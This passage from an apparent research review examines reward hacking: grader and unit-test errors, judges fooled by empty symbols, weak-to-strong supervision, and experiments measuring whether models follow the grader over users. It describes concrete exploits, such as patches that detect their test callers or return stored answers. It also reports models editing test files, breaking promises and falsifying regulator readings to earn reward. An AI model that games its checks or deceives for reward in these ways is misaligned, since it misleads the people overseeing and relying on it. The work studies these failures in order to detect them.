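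Xin also found a perfectly predictable false positive. One checker treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01%. It rejected every off-by-one answer when the correct answer was below 10,000, and accepted every one when the correct answer was 10,000 or more, whenever it returned a verdict. A policy would gain little from knowing this, since getting within one of a five-digit answer usually means solving most of the problem.

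### Unit tests accept wrong programs

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked language models to write patches that pass the tests for 49 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified without fixing the problems. Rajan ran each passing patch beside the project's real fix and counted it as a successful attack only if the two behaved differently. One such patch checks which function is calling it and skips the fix when called from two of the tests.

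Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. Both attackers saw the tests and the first 30 lines of the real fix. When Rajan withheld the fix, Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32.0%. It fell to 10.2% when Rajan counted only patches that differed from the real fix on a case stated in the task. This stricter standard excludes differences on other cases, some of which are harmless.

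Comparing the supposed exploits with the real fix changes the results. Gupta and Joshi give 28.5% for this benchmark, but that figure comes from an earlier version of the audit, which counted three tasks where the supposed exploit was the correct fix.

An attack shows what the tests permit, which may differ greatly from what models submit. Rajan therefore also examined 873 patches that had passed their tests, taken from the data used to train an open coding agent. Of these, 19.4% behaved differently from the real fix on a case described in the task, but most of the differences were harmless, such as a different ordering. A model reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes, and using a second reviewer gives a range of 6.4% to 10.5%. Two other training sets had rates of 5.4% and 2.3%. Among 1,344 passing patches by leading models on another benchmark, DeepSWE, reviewers confirmed only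 12 as wrong. No person labeled these cases, and the stricter reviews probably missed some wrong patches.

Tests can also reject correct solutions. An OpenAI audit that Rajan cites found such tests in at least 59.4% of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks. Adding tests doesn't necessarily help. When Rajan had a language model write new ones to block the exploits, 61.9% of those that gave a clear result rejected the real fix. A judge reported that the new tests had repaired seven of eight vulnerable tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

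### Judges mostly accept, and fixed tests miss the danger

Even GPT-4o accepts some empty answers. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), punctuation alone fooled it up to 35% of the time.

Huang and colleagues show that a judge's accuracy can reveal little about its behavior in training. They first had a small judge recheck the answers that a rule-based checker rejected. Training a model with both, rather than with the checker alone, raised its average score on six mathematics tests from 55.0 to 57.3. They then trained the judge on examples of correct verdicts. On a fixed set of answers that the checker had rejected, the share of correct answers the judge recognized rose from 49% to 62%, and its acceptances were more often right.

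But training with the better judge produced a worse model, with a best score of 55.6. After about 450 steps, the judge's scores surged, and GPT-4o's scores for the same answers later fell steeply. The model had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish. Models trained on two other datasets also exploited the judge.

Huang and colleagues tested both versions of the judge on deliberately worthless answers. Empty symbols fooled the original judge 23.6% of the time and the retrained one 29.5%, yet the policy visibly exploited only the retrained judge. Huang and colleagues suggest that the policy wasn't strong enough to exploit the original, but this is hard to reconcile with an exploit as simple as typing a brace. How often the policy happened to produce the trigger early in training may explain more, but they don't report this.

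Some judges did much better. One that gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning accepted empty symbols only 0.2% of the time. During training, its average score stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's.

### A large natural error that did not grow

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* follows a real grader error through training. The study preregistered its main comparisons and its threshold for a harmful effect before the training runs. It used MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each. A later project had added roughly 105 more tests per task.

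The study trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 tasks for 400 steps, using the original tests to grade one copy and the extra tests to grade the other. It repeated this with five random seeds, and then with two other model families.

Before training, the model wrote 16 programs for each task. A task's *leakiness* was the share of programs that failed the extra tests, out of those that passed the original ones. This check takes little compute, and it predicted where undeserved rewards would appear. The rank correlation between leakiness and the share of rewarded programs that were false positives was 0.80. On the 77 tasks the check had flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

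The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training. On 292 separate tasks, however, the model trained with them scored only 0.20 points lower than the other copy. The study put an upper limit of 0.75 points on the loss at 95% confidence, below the preregistered threshold of 1.5 points. This is reassuring, but both copies improved by less than three points, so a loss of 0.75 points would be a substantial part of the gain.

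The extra tests are also sometimes wrong. A review of all 2,821 false positives in the first model family found that 47.6% of the programs were actually wrong. The others had failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests, invalid inputs or time limits. Counting every program that failed the extra tests as wrong would have roughly doubled the estimated number of wrong programs.

Training still didn't increase the share of rewards that went to wrong programs, largely because a wrong program that passes gets the same advantage as a correct one in its group. Training clearly favored wrong programs only when every passing program in a group was wrong, which happened in 12% to 14% of groups with at least one pass.

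The model didn't develop a common trick in those groups either. In the largest recurring source of error, all 55 wrong programs were different, and a search for signs of deliberate test-gaming found none. Training mostly preserved mistakes that the untrained models already made. For 9 of the 11 recurring errors, the untrained models' wrong programs that passed the original tests gave the characteristic wrong output at least as often as the trained models' did. Each gap in these tests was specific to one task, unlike the planted trigger words.

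Two of the model families also trained for 800 steps and showed no sign of growth, but in one of them the study had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points. The result applies only to small models that wrote short programs. A model that could infer which three inputs the tests use might find more to exploit in the same suite.

The errors were concentrated enough to make repairs worthwhile. Fixing the tests for the worst 18 of the 250 tasks would remove about half of the false positives.

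### Error rates change with the model

An auditor usually checks a fixed set of outputs, but a grader used in training has to judge whatever the current model writes. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues had 15 language models answer more than 4,000 questions and judge one another's answers without an answer key. Stronger models' mistakes were harder to spot. According to figures Gupta and Joshi quote from the paper, the share of wrong answers that a judge caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers became stronger.

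Suppose the judge accepts 95% of correct answers from both weak and strong models. J then falls from 0.63 for the weak model to 0.12 for the strong one, so learning slows greatly. But the number of undeserved rewards may fall too, because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes. If the weak model is wrong on 70% of questions and the strong model on 10%, the judge wrongly rewards 22% of all the weak model's answers and 8% of the strong model's. The remaining undeserved rewards are concentrated on the questions that the strong model can't answer, where the judge gives it the least guidance.

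False negatives also vary with difficulty. In the same experiments, judges rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of questions and 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter. Huang and colleagues found a milder effect in rule-based checkers, which recognized fewer correct answers from stronger models, partly because those models can solve problems whose answers are more complex.

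These comparisons use different models, so they are only indirect evidence about a single model that improves in training, but there is also some direct evidence. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run with a weak medical judge in which the share of newly credited rubric items that were credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend. Xu and colleagues rechecked the attempts made during two training runs and found that the checker had wrongly rejected about 20% of them on average. Early in training, the checker found no correct attempt for half of the questions, but only 35% actually had none. Under GRPO, the model learned nothing from the questions whose correct attempts were all rejected.

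For graders that have an answer key or tests, Gupta and Joshi still consider steady drift a hypothesis. Repeating the audit on the model's latest outputs would test it.

### From an audit to an estimate

An error rate alone doesn't show how much a policy could gain by predicting the grader. To estimate that gain, an auditor has to divide the errors into random errors, systematic errors that the policy can't reach, and exploitable errors.

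Grading the same outputs several times gives a rough measure of a grader's randomness. A judge's verdict may change between runs, while unit test results rarely do. Consistent errors still need to be sorted into those that follow a pattern the policy could learn and those that are unrelated to each other.

Auditors can look for systematic errors by *fuzzing*, or feeding a program many awkward inputs to see where it fails. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) built deliberately faulty checkers for mathematics, structured commands and code. These checkers accepted 56% to 87% of the wrong outputs in the fuzzing sets. A simple search through ready-made answers to the mathematics tasks found an exploit within two tries in 94 of 100 trials.

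Those rates are high because Ray designed the outputs to expose the faults. In the same kind of test, a widely used mathematics checker accepted 10 of 60 wrong outputs. All ten contained the right number, but not as a clearly marked final answer, so whether accepting them was an error depends on what the designers asked for.

Fuzzing shows which errors exist, but an auditor has to examine a policy's own rewarded outputs to learn which of those errors the policy reaches. Rajan did this for 384 software repairs from a training dataset released by Nvidia. All had passed their tests, and reviewers judged 9 of them (2.3%) to be wrong.

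The tests are consistent, so we can treat the random part as zero. Seven of the nine patches were incomplete or broke something else. An intent-following policy makes such mistakes too, so they don't give an evaluator-model policy an advantage. In the other two cases, the tests checked only unrelated changes, so a patch could pass while ignoring the reported problem. Knowing this could save a policy some work, but it would raise the score only if the policy would otherwise have failed.

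None of the nine patches was tailored to the tests. If the true share of tailored patches were above 0.8%, a sample of 384 would have a more than 95% chance of containing at least one. So, assuming that the reviewers would have recognized such a patch, the exploitable part is probably below 0.8% of rewarded attempts for this policy and these tasks. The data behind the open coding agent did contain tailored patches. One made an exception for the exact path that a test checked, and another recognized the test's random numbers and returned stored answers.

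A policy that became better at predicting tests could exploit more of the graders' existing errors. Sonnet 5.5's attacks without the real fix give a rough estimate of the possible gain. They produced a patch that differed on a stated case in 10.2% of tasks, and the attacker could read the tests, which is equivalent to predicting them perfectly. If a policy truly solves 80% of its tasks and loopholes are equally common in the rest, it could gain about two percentage points (0.20 × 10.2%).

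The true gain could be larger, because one attacker won't find every loophole, or smaller, because loopholes may be less common on tasks the policy can't otherwise solve. Across 134 public submissions to the benchmark, models passed 63.5% of the time on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could exploit when it saw part of the real fix, and 25.7% of the time on the others.

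## Experiments on learners trained by weaker supervisors

Audits can estimate how much a policy could gain by predicting its grader, but not whether training would teach it to do so. One way to study this is to leave out reward and look only at what a model learns from flawed judgments. Researchers train a strong model on answers, or *labels*, from a weaker model, then test it on new questions for which they have both the weak model's answers and the correct ones. They score separately how well the strong model does the task and how well it predicts the weak model's answers, including the mistakes.

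Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced this design at OpenAI. They wanted to know how people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a small model to stand in for the person. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on the result. They also trained the large model on correct labels, which gave a *ceiling* for its accuracy. Their main measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

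(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that predicted its supervisor perfectly would also be right 60% of the time, so it would recover none of the gap.

Students almost always did better than their supervisors, but the size of the gain depended on the task. On 22 sets of language questions, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest supervisors, but sometimes more than 40% when supervisor and student were similar in size. When predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people preferred, students usually recovered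 only about 10%.

Reward models perform that last task, so the poorest result is also the most relevant to graders. Burns and colleagues leave the reason open. In one experiment, though, they first trained the student to write the replies in the dataset, without showing it which ones people preferred. This raised recovery by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, which suggests that the student had previously lacked a concept of a good reply that the labels could elicit.

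### How often students share the supervisor's errors

On yes/no questions, three measurements are enough to work out how often a student repeats its supervisor's mistakes. Let w be the supervisor's accuracy, s the student's accuracy and a the share of questions on which they agree. When the supervisor is right, agreeing with it and being right are the same thing, so a and s can differ only because of the questions that the supervisor gets wrong. The share of those questions on which the student gives the same wrong answer is

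c = 1/2 + (a − s) / (2(1 − w))

With w = 60%, s = 70% and a = 75%, the student shares 56% of the supervisor's errors. The student may not have learned all of these from the supervisor, since any two wrong answers to a yes/no question match.

Burns and colleagues found that students' agreement with their supervisors was often noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy, so the students must have reproduced some of the supervisors' errors. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. The student seems to have learned the task before it learned the supervisor's mistakes.

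Larger students shared fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to imitate them. Burns and colleagues suggest that another model's mistakes may be hard for a pretrained model to fit from limited data.

They also tried training the student partly on its own answers. For the largest students, the target gave up to 75% of the weight to the student's current answer and the rest to the supervisor's label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, typical recovery on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student imitated fewer mistakes. In a few settings, the student's agreement with the supervisor fell below its own accuracy, so by the formula above it shared less than half of the supervisor's errors. The method can only work if the student already knows much of the task, so on these questions the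 labels probably served more to indicate the task than to teach it.

### Making the errors easier to imitate

In another experiment, Burns and colleagues controlled how easily the student could reproduce the supervisor's errors. They trained simple classifiers on the numbers that a language model computes internally for a set of science questions. One classifier, the supervisor, used only some of these numbers, and the student used all of them, so the student could in principle reproduce all of the supervisor's labels. The student was barely more accurate than the supervisor. When the researchers replaced the supervisor's errors with the same number of random ones, the student was much more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

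They then combined the two by randomly flipping some of an imitable supervisor's labels. The student was about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips. In the equation score = r* + b + noise, it had learned r* + b and averaged out the noise.

The most extreme test added the supervisor's verdict to each question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" Average recovery fell from around 20% to 0.2%. Training students partly on their own answers had recovered about 80% on the original tasks, but now recovered less than 5%. The labels contained the same errors as before and had only become easier to predict. Similarly, a coding model can more easily predict how it will be graded if it can read the tests.

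### Why random labels do so little harm

Image classifiers can tolerate far more random error than this. Rolnick and colleagues trained networks to recognize handwritten digits, adding up to 100 randomly labeled examples for each correctly labeled one. At 100 to one, a digit has its correct label about 10.9% of the time and each of the nine wrong labels about 9.9% of the time. The best network still recognized 91% of new digits, because the random labels largely canceled out. To reach 90% accuracy, networks needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels per correct one, and about 10,000 when there were 50.

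The networks also stayed accurate when some wrong labels were more common than others, provided the correct label was still the most common. In all of these tests, though, the wrong label could depend on which digit the image showed but never on how that particular image looked, so a network couldn't learn that, say, faintly written sevens would be labeled as ones. A weak supervisor's mistakes do follow this sort of pattern, because they are concentrated on certain kinds of question.

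### Which errors a student keeps

Recent theory explains what happens to such errors. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyze students that are linear, meaning that training on a mixture of two sets of labels gives the same mixture of the two resulting students. In their main case,

student's error = error it would have with correct labels + the part of the supervisor's error it can represent

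where errors are average squares. Suppose a supervisor marks down both essays in blue ink and essays in the first person. A student that sees only typed text can't represent the prejudice about ink, which looks like noise and averages out, but it can learn the prejudice about the first person.

A supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to its student's. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. This can happen if the supervisor's error has two parts, of sizes 4 and 1, and the student would have an error of 2 even with correct labels. The student's error is then 3 if it can represent only the smaller part and 6 if it can represent only the larger one.

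*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) similarly concludes that students reproduce the teacher's error in full within what they learn and suppress it elsewhere. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), having few teacher labels can by itself filter out the teacher's error while letting the true signal through. Burns and colleagues expected unlimited labels to lead to perfect imitation, and *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) points out that a student imitating a biased teacher can keep the teacher's errors however much data it has. More labels therefore help remove random errors but may teach the student the systematic ones more thoroughly.

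The finding that larger students copied fewer mistakes is consistent with this theory, even though larger models can presumably represent more. Those students had no earlier reason to learn how small models go wrong. Language models do have reason to learn how people go wrong, because they train on enormous amounts of human writing. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so their own results may be too optimistic.

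In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied errors that come from a misleading pattern in the supervisor's training data. For example, most pictures of cows show pastures and most pictures of camels show deserts, so a supervisor may partly learn to recognize the background. In their mathematical model, a student with enough labels always improves on its supervisor if unusual pictures, such as cows in deserts, are equally common in the student's and the supervisor's training data. If they aren't, the student can fail to improve even with unlimited labels.

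Experiments on four image datasets showed the same pattern. When the supervisor had learned from an unbalanced set of pictures, students gained less from a balanced set than from an equally unbalanced one, probably because a balanced set contains more of the pictures that the supervisor mislabels. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about, with a milder penalty for contradicting a label, improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons.

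### Modeling the supervisor's errors to remove them

A student that can predict its supervisor's mistakes could also use those predictions to correct them. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents at Anthropic research weak-to-strong training. On a dataset of chat preferences, two researchers had spent a week tuning four existing methods and recovered at most 23% of the performance gap. Within five days, the agents found a method that recovered 97% and also worked on mathematics and code.

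Another of their methods, which recovered 78%, estimates how the weak teacher's error rates vary with the example and combines that with the strong model's judgment. Suppose the strong model gives a short reply a 70% chance of being better than a long one, but the teacher picks the long one. If the teacher picks the long reply 95% of the time when it is better and 80% of the time when it is worse, the short reply still has a 66% chance of being better. If the teacher had no bias toward length and those figures were 90% and 20%, the chance would fall to 34%, and the method would accept the teacher's choice.

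This result shows that a model of the supervisor's errors can serve or undermine the designers' intent, depending on how training uses it. But correcting those errors requires another source of information about the right answer, here the strong model's own judgment. When Wen and colleagues tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which could have been chance. They attribute the small gain to weak signals from the model's own preferences and suspect a better way of asking for those preferences would help.

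Some methods train a model without the supervisor's labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports a task on which five people were right only 60% of the time, while a model trained without human labels reached 80%, the same as when it was trained on correct labels. But the method failed on a made-up preference for poems that mention the sun, because the model could not infer that preference from its own idea of a good poem. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) found that such methods tend to predict whatever feature is most prominent to the model. For instance, when the task was to identify sexually explicit comments, the predictions of most methods tracked toxicity at least as closely as explicitness. Training without the supervisor's labels therefore avoids the supervisor's errors but also loses the evidence those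 labels give about what people want.

Comparing supervisors with one another doesn't always show whether a student should learn from them. Li and Cai give an example with two supervisors and two possible sets of correct answers. A student trained on the first supervisor's labels does better than that supervisor under one set and worse under the other. A researcher couldn't tell the two cases apart without some correct labels, because everything else they could observe is identical.

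### Wrong labels drawn from the model's own mistakes

In reinforcement learning, a wrong label affects training only when the model's answer matches it or when it causes the grader to reject a correct answer. The harm therefore depends on which wrong answers the model tends to give. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang tested an especially unfavorable case, in which the wrong labels were answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model they then trained. They first removed any of these answers that they found to be correct. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong labels grew, by nearly 10 points in the worst case.

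With the entirely wrong key, the model earned about two and a half times as much reward as with the correct one, because it already tended to give that key's wrong answers. *SIMIT* (2026) likewise notes that errors concentrated on questions a model already gets wrong reinforce its mistakes. The model with the wrong key finished no better than one that Zhu and Kang rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Given several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer than the untrained model, so training had apparently made it less likely to try approaches that could work.

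A key of random numbers did even more damage and pushed accuracy below the untrained model's. This is consistent with the results for digits, where the correct label was always the most common one. A key with no correct answers rejects every correct response, so its false-negative rate is 1 and J = 1 − α − β can't be above zero. But J doesn't explain why the random key was worse, since that key had the lower false-positive rate and so a J closer to zero. Perhaps the model still had to work on the problems to match its own earlier answers, whereas it could match a random number only by luck.

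Human errors also carried over into reinforcement learning. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a widely used dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. They then trained five models on the original examples and on the corrected ones. The models were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the originals.

### Copying a label is different from seeking approval

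A supervised student that repeats its supervisor's mistakes has learned to predict them, perhaps through a simple rule. Burns and colleagues flipped the labels of the longest questions, and students quickly learned this error. Like the models that learned to write "Certainly", these students may have learned only a habit. The high agreement in these experiments is therefore evidence that b is learnable, but not that training produces an evaluator-model policy.

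Supervised students also can't seek out their supervisor's mistakes. Suppose a supervisor wrongly approves 1% of replies, all of which contain a certain phrase. A student that copies this error loses one percentage point of accuracy, because the examples are fixed and the phrase stays rare. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes the replies, so if it discovers that the phrase earns approval, it can use it every time. However, reinforcement learning can't reward the phrase until the policy writes it, while a supervised student can learn from a wrong label that it would never have produced itself.

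A reward model trained on weak labels could be accurate on ordinary replies and still fail once a policy is trained against it. Burns and colleagues measured only accuracy. They left out the reinforcement learning step and listed whether such a reward model would remain reliable during it as a question for future work.

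## Experiments that set the grader's preferences against the user's

A model can copy a supervisor's errors without aiming at the supervisor's approval, so researchers need another way to find out what it is aiming at. Watching ordinary training more closely has limits. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) considers a monitor with a complete record of a training run, including every prompt, answer and verdict. If the grader accepts ten answers, training proceeds identically and leaves the same record whether all ten are correct or four are false positives. No monitor can tell the two cases apart without other information about which answers are correct.

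Ordinary tasks don't reveal a model's aims either, but an experimenter can set the grader's preferences against the users' and see which the model follows. For example, the experimenter could convince a coding model that its grader rewards one style of code and its users prefer another, then ask it to write a program.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues built their measure of reward-seeking on this idea. They changed a model's beliefs by *synthetic document finetuning*. A language model first wrote thousands of documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, set in a world where a false claim is true. They then trained the model they were studying to predict this text. In one invented transcript of a company meeting, a speaker explains that OpenAI's chief executive regards double quotation marks in code as reflecting the company's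 values.

The documents describe what each party prefers but never show an AI model acting on those preferences, because the model might then simply imitate the behavior. The preferences concern three choices in Python that don't affect whether a program is correct:

- building a list with a compact expression called a *list comprehension*, or with a loop
- writing text in single or double quotation marks
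- catching errors, or letting the program stop

Teaching a model one new belief, such as that its grader likes list comprehensions, isn't enough to test whether it seeks reward. If the model starts writing more comprehensions, it may be seeking reward, but the training may also have made comprehensions more salient, or the model may have inferred that users like them too. The team saw this kind of inference in early trials. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional EU law that required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must want code that complies with EU law, and wrote comprehensions.

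The team therefore set the grader against a second party and trained two copies of each model. One copy learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other learns the reverse. The *grader gap* is

(rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users prefer loops) − (rate of comprehensions when users prefer them and the grader prefers loops)

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. A negative gap would mean the users' preference had more influence than the grader's.

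A simple model shows what the subtraction removes. Let m be the rate of comprehensions if neither preference had any influence, including any general effect of reading so much about them. Let g be the grader's influence and d the other party's. If these simply add up, then

gap = (m + g − d) − (m − g + d) = 2(g − d)

The general effect m cancels, but the gap shows only the difference between the two influences, so it is zero whether a model ignores both parties or gives them equal weight.

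Percentages also have a ceiling, so gaps are hard to compare when one model already uses a style almost all the time. For averages over many tasks, the team therefore used *log-odds*, the logarithm of the ratio of how often something happens to how often it doesn't. A rise from 50% to 75% and a rise from 90% to 96.4% both triple the odds, so they count equally.

As further controls, the opposing party varies among the worldwide community of developers who use AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership, and the EU law, which should matter least. Both sides of each conflict get the same number of documents and almost exactly the same amount of text. Some copies are trained on documents about conflicts that don't involve the grader, such as users against the EU law. The gaps in these conflicts could also grow if training made a model more responsive to any preference described in its documents.

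### Checking the measure on models with known aims

Nobody knows in advance which party an ordinary model follows, so the team first tried the measure on models trained to follow a particular party. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, tasks in which the grader, the users and the leadership wanted different things. They told it to favor one party, kept the attempts in which it did, rewrote its reasoning to remove any sign of the instruction, and trained it on the result.

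On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified which party each of the three models favored. When choosing between comprehensions and loops, the model trained to favor the grader had a gap of 81 points against users. But on three other sets of tasks, the model trained to favor users still leaned slightly toward the grader. The original gpt-oss-120b leaned further that way, so the measure at least got the direction of the change right. The team attributes the remaining lean to weak training of this model, which is plausible because more varied training data had reduced it. The result suggests that changes between two versions of a model are more trustworthy than the absolute size of a gap.

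The next check used models the team hadn't built. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had used reinforcement learning to train two models on coding tasks with unit tests, and both had learned to pass by editing the test files. The table shows how strongly the grader's preference affected their use of comprehensions, averaged over the three opposing parties:

| Model | Grader gap before training to hack | Grader gap after |
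|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mention editing test files, and a habit of editing them wouldn't by itself make a model choose loops when it believes the grader prefers loops. Training on one kind of hack therefore seems to have strengthened a more general tendency to follow the grader, at least in gpt-oss-120b. Redwood had also noticed that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster than Kimi K2.5 and reasoned about it more explicitly.

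### How o3 changed during training

The main experiment used four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The team finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions of conflict. They then examined the style of the code these copies wrote in 14 kinds of task.

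On average, the gap in the grader's favor grew between the first checkpoint and the last, against each party it was compared with. Gaps between the other parties changed much less. The growth in the grader's advantage was clear on short Python tasks but uncertain on a set of longer programming exercises. On tasks that combined code with an ethical dilemma, the grader's advantage over users probably shrank.

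Quotation marks and loops matter little, so the team also tested honesty. In one task, the model can finish a programming job only by using a certain file-editing tool. A supervisor will grant the necessary access only if the model promises never to use that tool. The model can keep the promise and report failure, or break it and finish the job. The team again trained two copies of each checkpoint with opposite beliefs:

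| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion and the leadership wants honesty | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants completion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The copy of the late checkpoint that believed the grader rewarded honesty kept its promise most of the time, even though its documents described a leadership that wanted the job done. Someone who saw only that copy might conclude that training had made the model honest.

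The late checkpoint had already broken the promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents. Learning that the grader rewards completion didn't make it less honest, but learning that the grader rewards honesty made it much more honest. Perhaps it already expected graders to reward finished work, as the unit tests in much of its training would have done. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting point. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made both copies more honest. That effect is part of m, so it cancels out in the gap.

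In a second test of honesty, the model had to report readings to a regulator, and there would be bad consequences unless it falsified them. The gap was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one. These results fit the toy model's prediction that reward-seeking can grow during training, but they come from a single training run. They also come from o3 before safety training, which might have changed how it resolves such conflicts.

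The experimenters built a conflict into each of these tests, so the results show which side a model takes in that kind of conflict but not how often such conflicts arise in training or use. If they arose in 2% of episodes, and the model resolved them as it did here, a gap of 78 points would mean that the grader's preference determined the model's behavior in about 1.6% of all episodes. A gap of 16 points would mean about 0.3%. The actual rate of conflict would have to be measured by auditing graders or observing models at work, and it might differ greatly between a mathematics exercise and a month-long software project.

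### Why not just state the preference in the prompt?

Telling the model what the grader and the users prefer, in the same prompt as the task, would be much easier, but a capable model may recognize an explicit conflict as a test. A reward-seeking model might then reason that whoever designed the test wants it to side with the users, and do so to get a good score. It would behave exactly like an intent-following model, so the experiment couldn't distinguish the two.

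Højmark and colleagues also tried this method. It worked on models explicitly instructed to please one party above all others. In their tests, both the early and late o3 checkpoints favored the grader, but the late one didn't reliably favor it more. When the preferences appeared in the system's or developer's instructions, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps. When they appeared in the user's message, the gap between grader and users grew from 56 points in the early checkpoint to 69 in the late one, while the gap between grader and leadership stayed about the same, at 50 and 48.

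Small changes in wording could reverse the result. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model with safety training, favored the grader by 19 and 40 points in two comparisons. When the team added one line that made the task look like part of an evaluation, the gaps became −9 and −5. In one case the model wrote in its reasoning, "maybe this is trap to see if model chooses grading over OpenAI?"

The o3 checkpoints rarely expressed such explicit suspicion. More often, the late checkpoint reasoned at length about what the evaluation might be for, which made it hard to tell why it chose as it did. It was also worse than the early checkpoint at following instructions in general, which would shrink its gap regardless of what it was trying to do.

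These are good reasons to distrust the prompt method, but the argument is partly circular. The team expected reward-seeking to grow during training, and they distrust the prompt method partly because it didn't show this growth. A skeptic could instead doubt the documents because the two methods disagree. Højmark and colleagues think the documents are less likely to be at fault, since following the grader is a good way to earn reward and related behavior has increased during training in other studies.

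The document method could fail in the same way if models learned to recognize planted beliefs. The team searched about 80,000 samples of the finetuned models' reasoning for signs of this and found one that suggested the grading information might be a red herring. The search could detect only doubts that appeared in the written reasoning, and the team isn't sure the method will keep working on more capable models.

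### Other explanations for the growing gap

The late checkpoint might simply have been better at recalling what it had read. All four checkpoints recalled the preferences well when asked directly, but later checkpoints mentioned them more often while working on tasks. On the ten kinds of task the team added for the o3 experiment, the share of the longest reasoning samples that mentioned the preferences rose from about 1% to 11%.

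The team checked whether this explained the growth by repeating the analysis using only samples in which the model correctly recalled at least one party's preference and got none wrong. The average gap still grew, but this is limited evidence against that explanation because the filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's samples on each of the ten added tasks.

In their reasoning, the models also mentioned the grader's preferences far more than anyone else's. In one published example, the late checkpoint recalled that the grader liked single quotes and used them. It didn't mention that the leadership preferred double quotes, so it may not have noticed the conflict. In another, it recalled that the leadership regarded any broken commitment as a serious failure, considered how its work would be graded, and broke its promise anyway. Both count as reward-seeking under the team's definition,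 but they may need different remedies. A reminder of what users want might be enough in the first case, but in the second the model had already recalled what the leadership wanted. Since the team picked these examples by hand, they don't show which case is more common.

A model's aims may affect what it remembers. After reading about a conflict between the leadership's preference and the EU law's, the model trained to please the leadership named the law's preference correctly only 27% of the time. When the team trained it on the EU documents alone, it named that preference correctly every time. In some of its wrong answers, it recalled both preferences, then reasoned about what the leadership would want and gave the leadership's.

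The subject of the tests might also favor the grader. Code graders have more to do with programming than company leaders do, so a model that thinks more about programming might think more about graders. Setting the grader against Python's official style guide would test this, but the team hasn't done so. But the gap also grew on tasks that placed the code in situations such as a decision about disabling a monitoring system, which makes this explanation less likely.

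The style tests have another weakness as evidence against intent-following. The person asking for a program usually expressed no preference about loops or quotation marks, and the documents described only what developers in general like. A model could reasonably infer that this user didn't care, and so follow the grader's preference. The broken promise is better evidence because the supervisor had asked for a specific commitment.

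### Exploiting errors that training never rewarded

A model that has learned a general lesson about its grader should also exploit errors that it was never rewarded for exploiting. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested this at Anthropic with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They first trained it on synthetic documents describing 52 fictional biases of reward models, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong, and penalizing advice to see a doctor.

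They then used example responses and reinforcement learning to train the model to exploit 47 of the biases. They held out the other five, including a supposed preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. They removed examples in which any of these five could have applied, and the simulated reward model neither rewarded nor penalized responses that exploited them. The model still began to exploit the held-out biases much more often.

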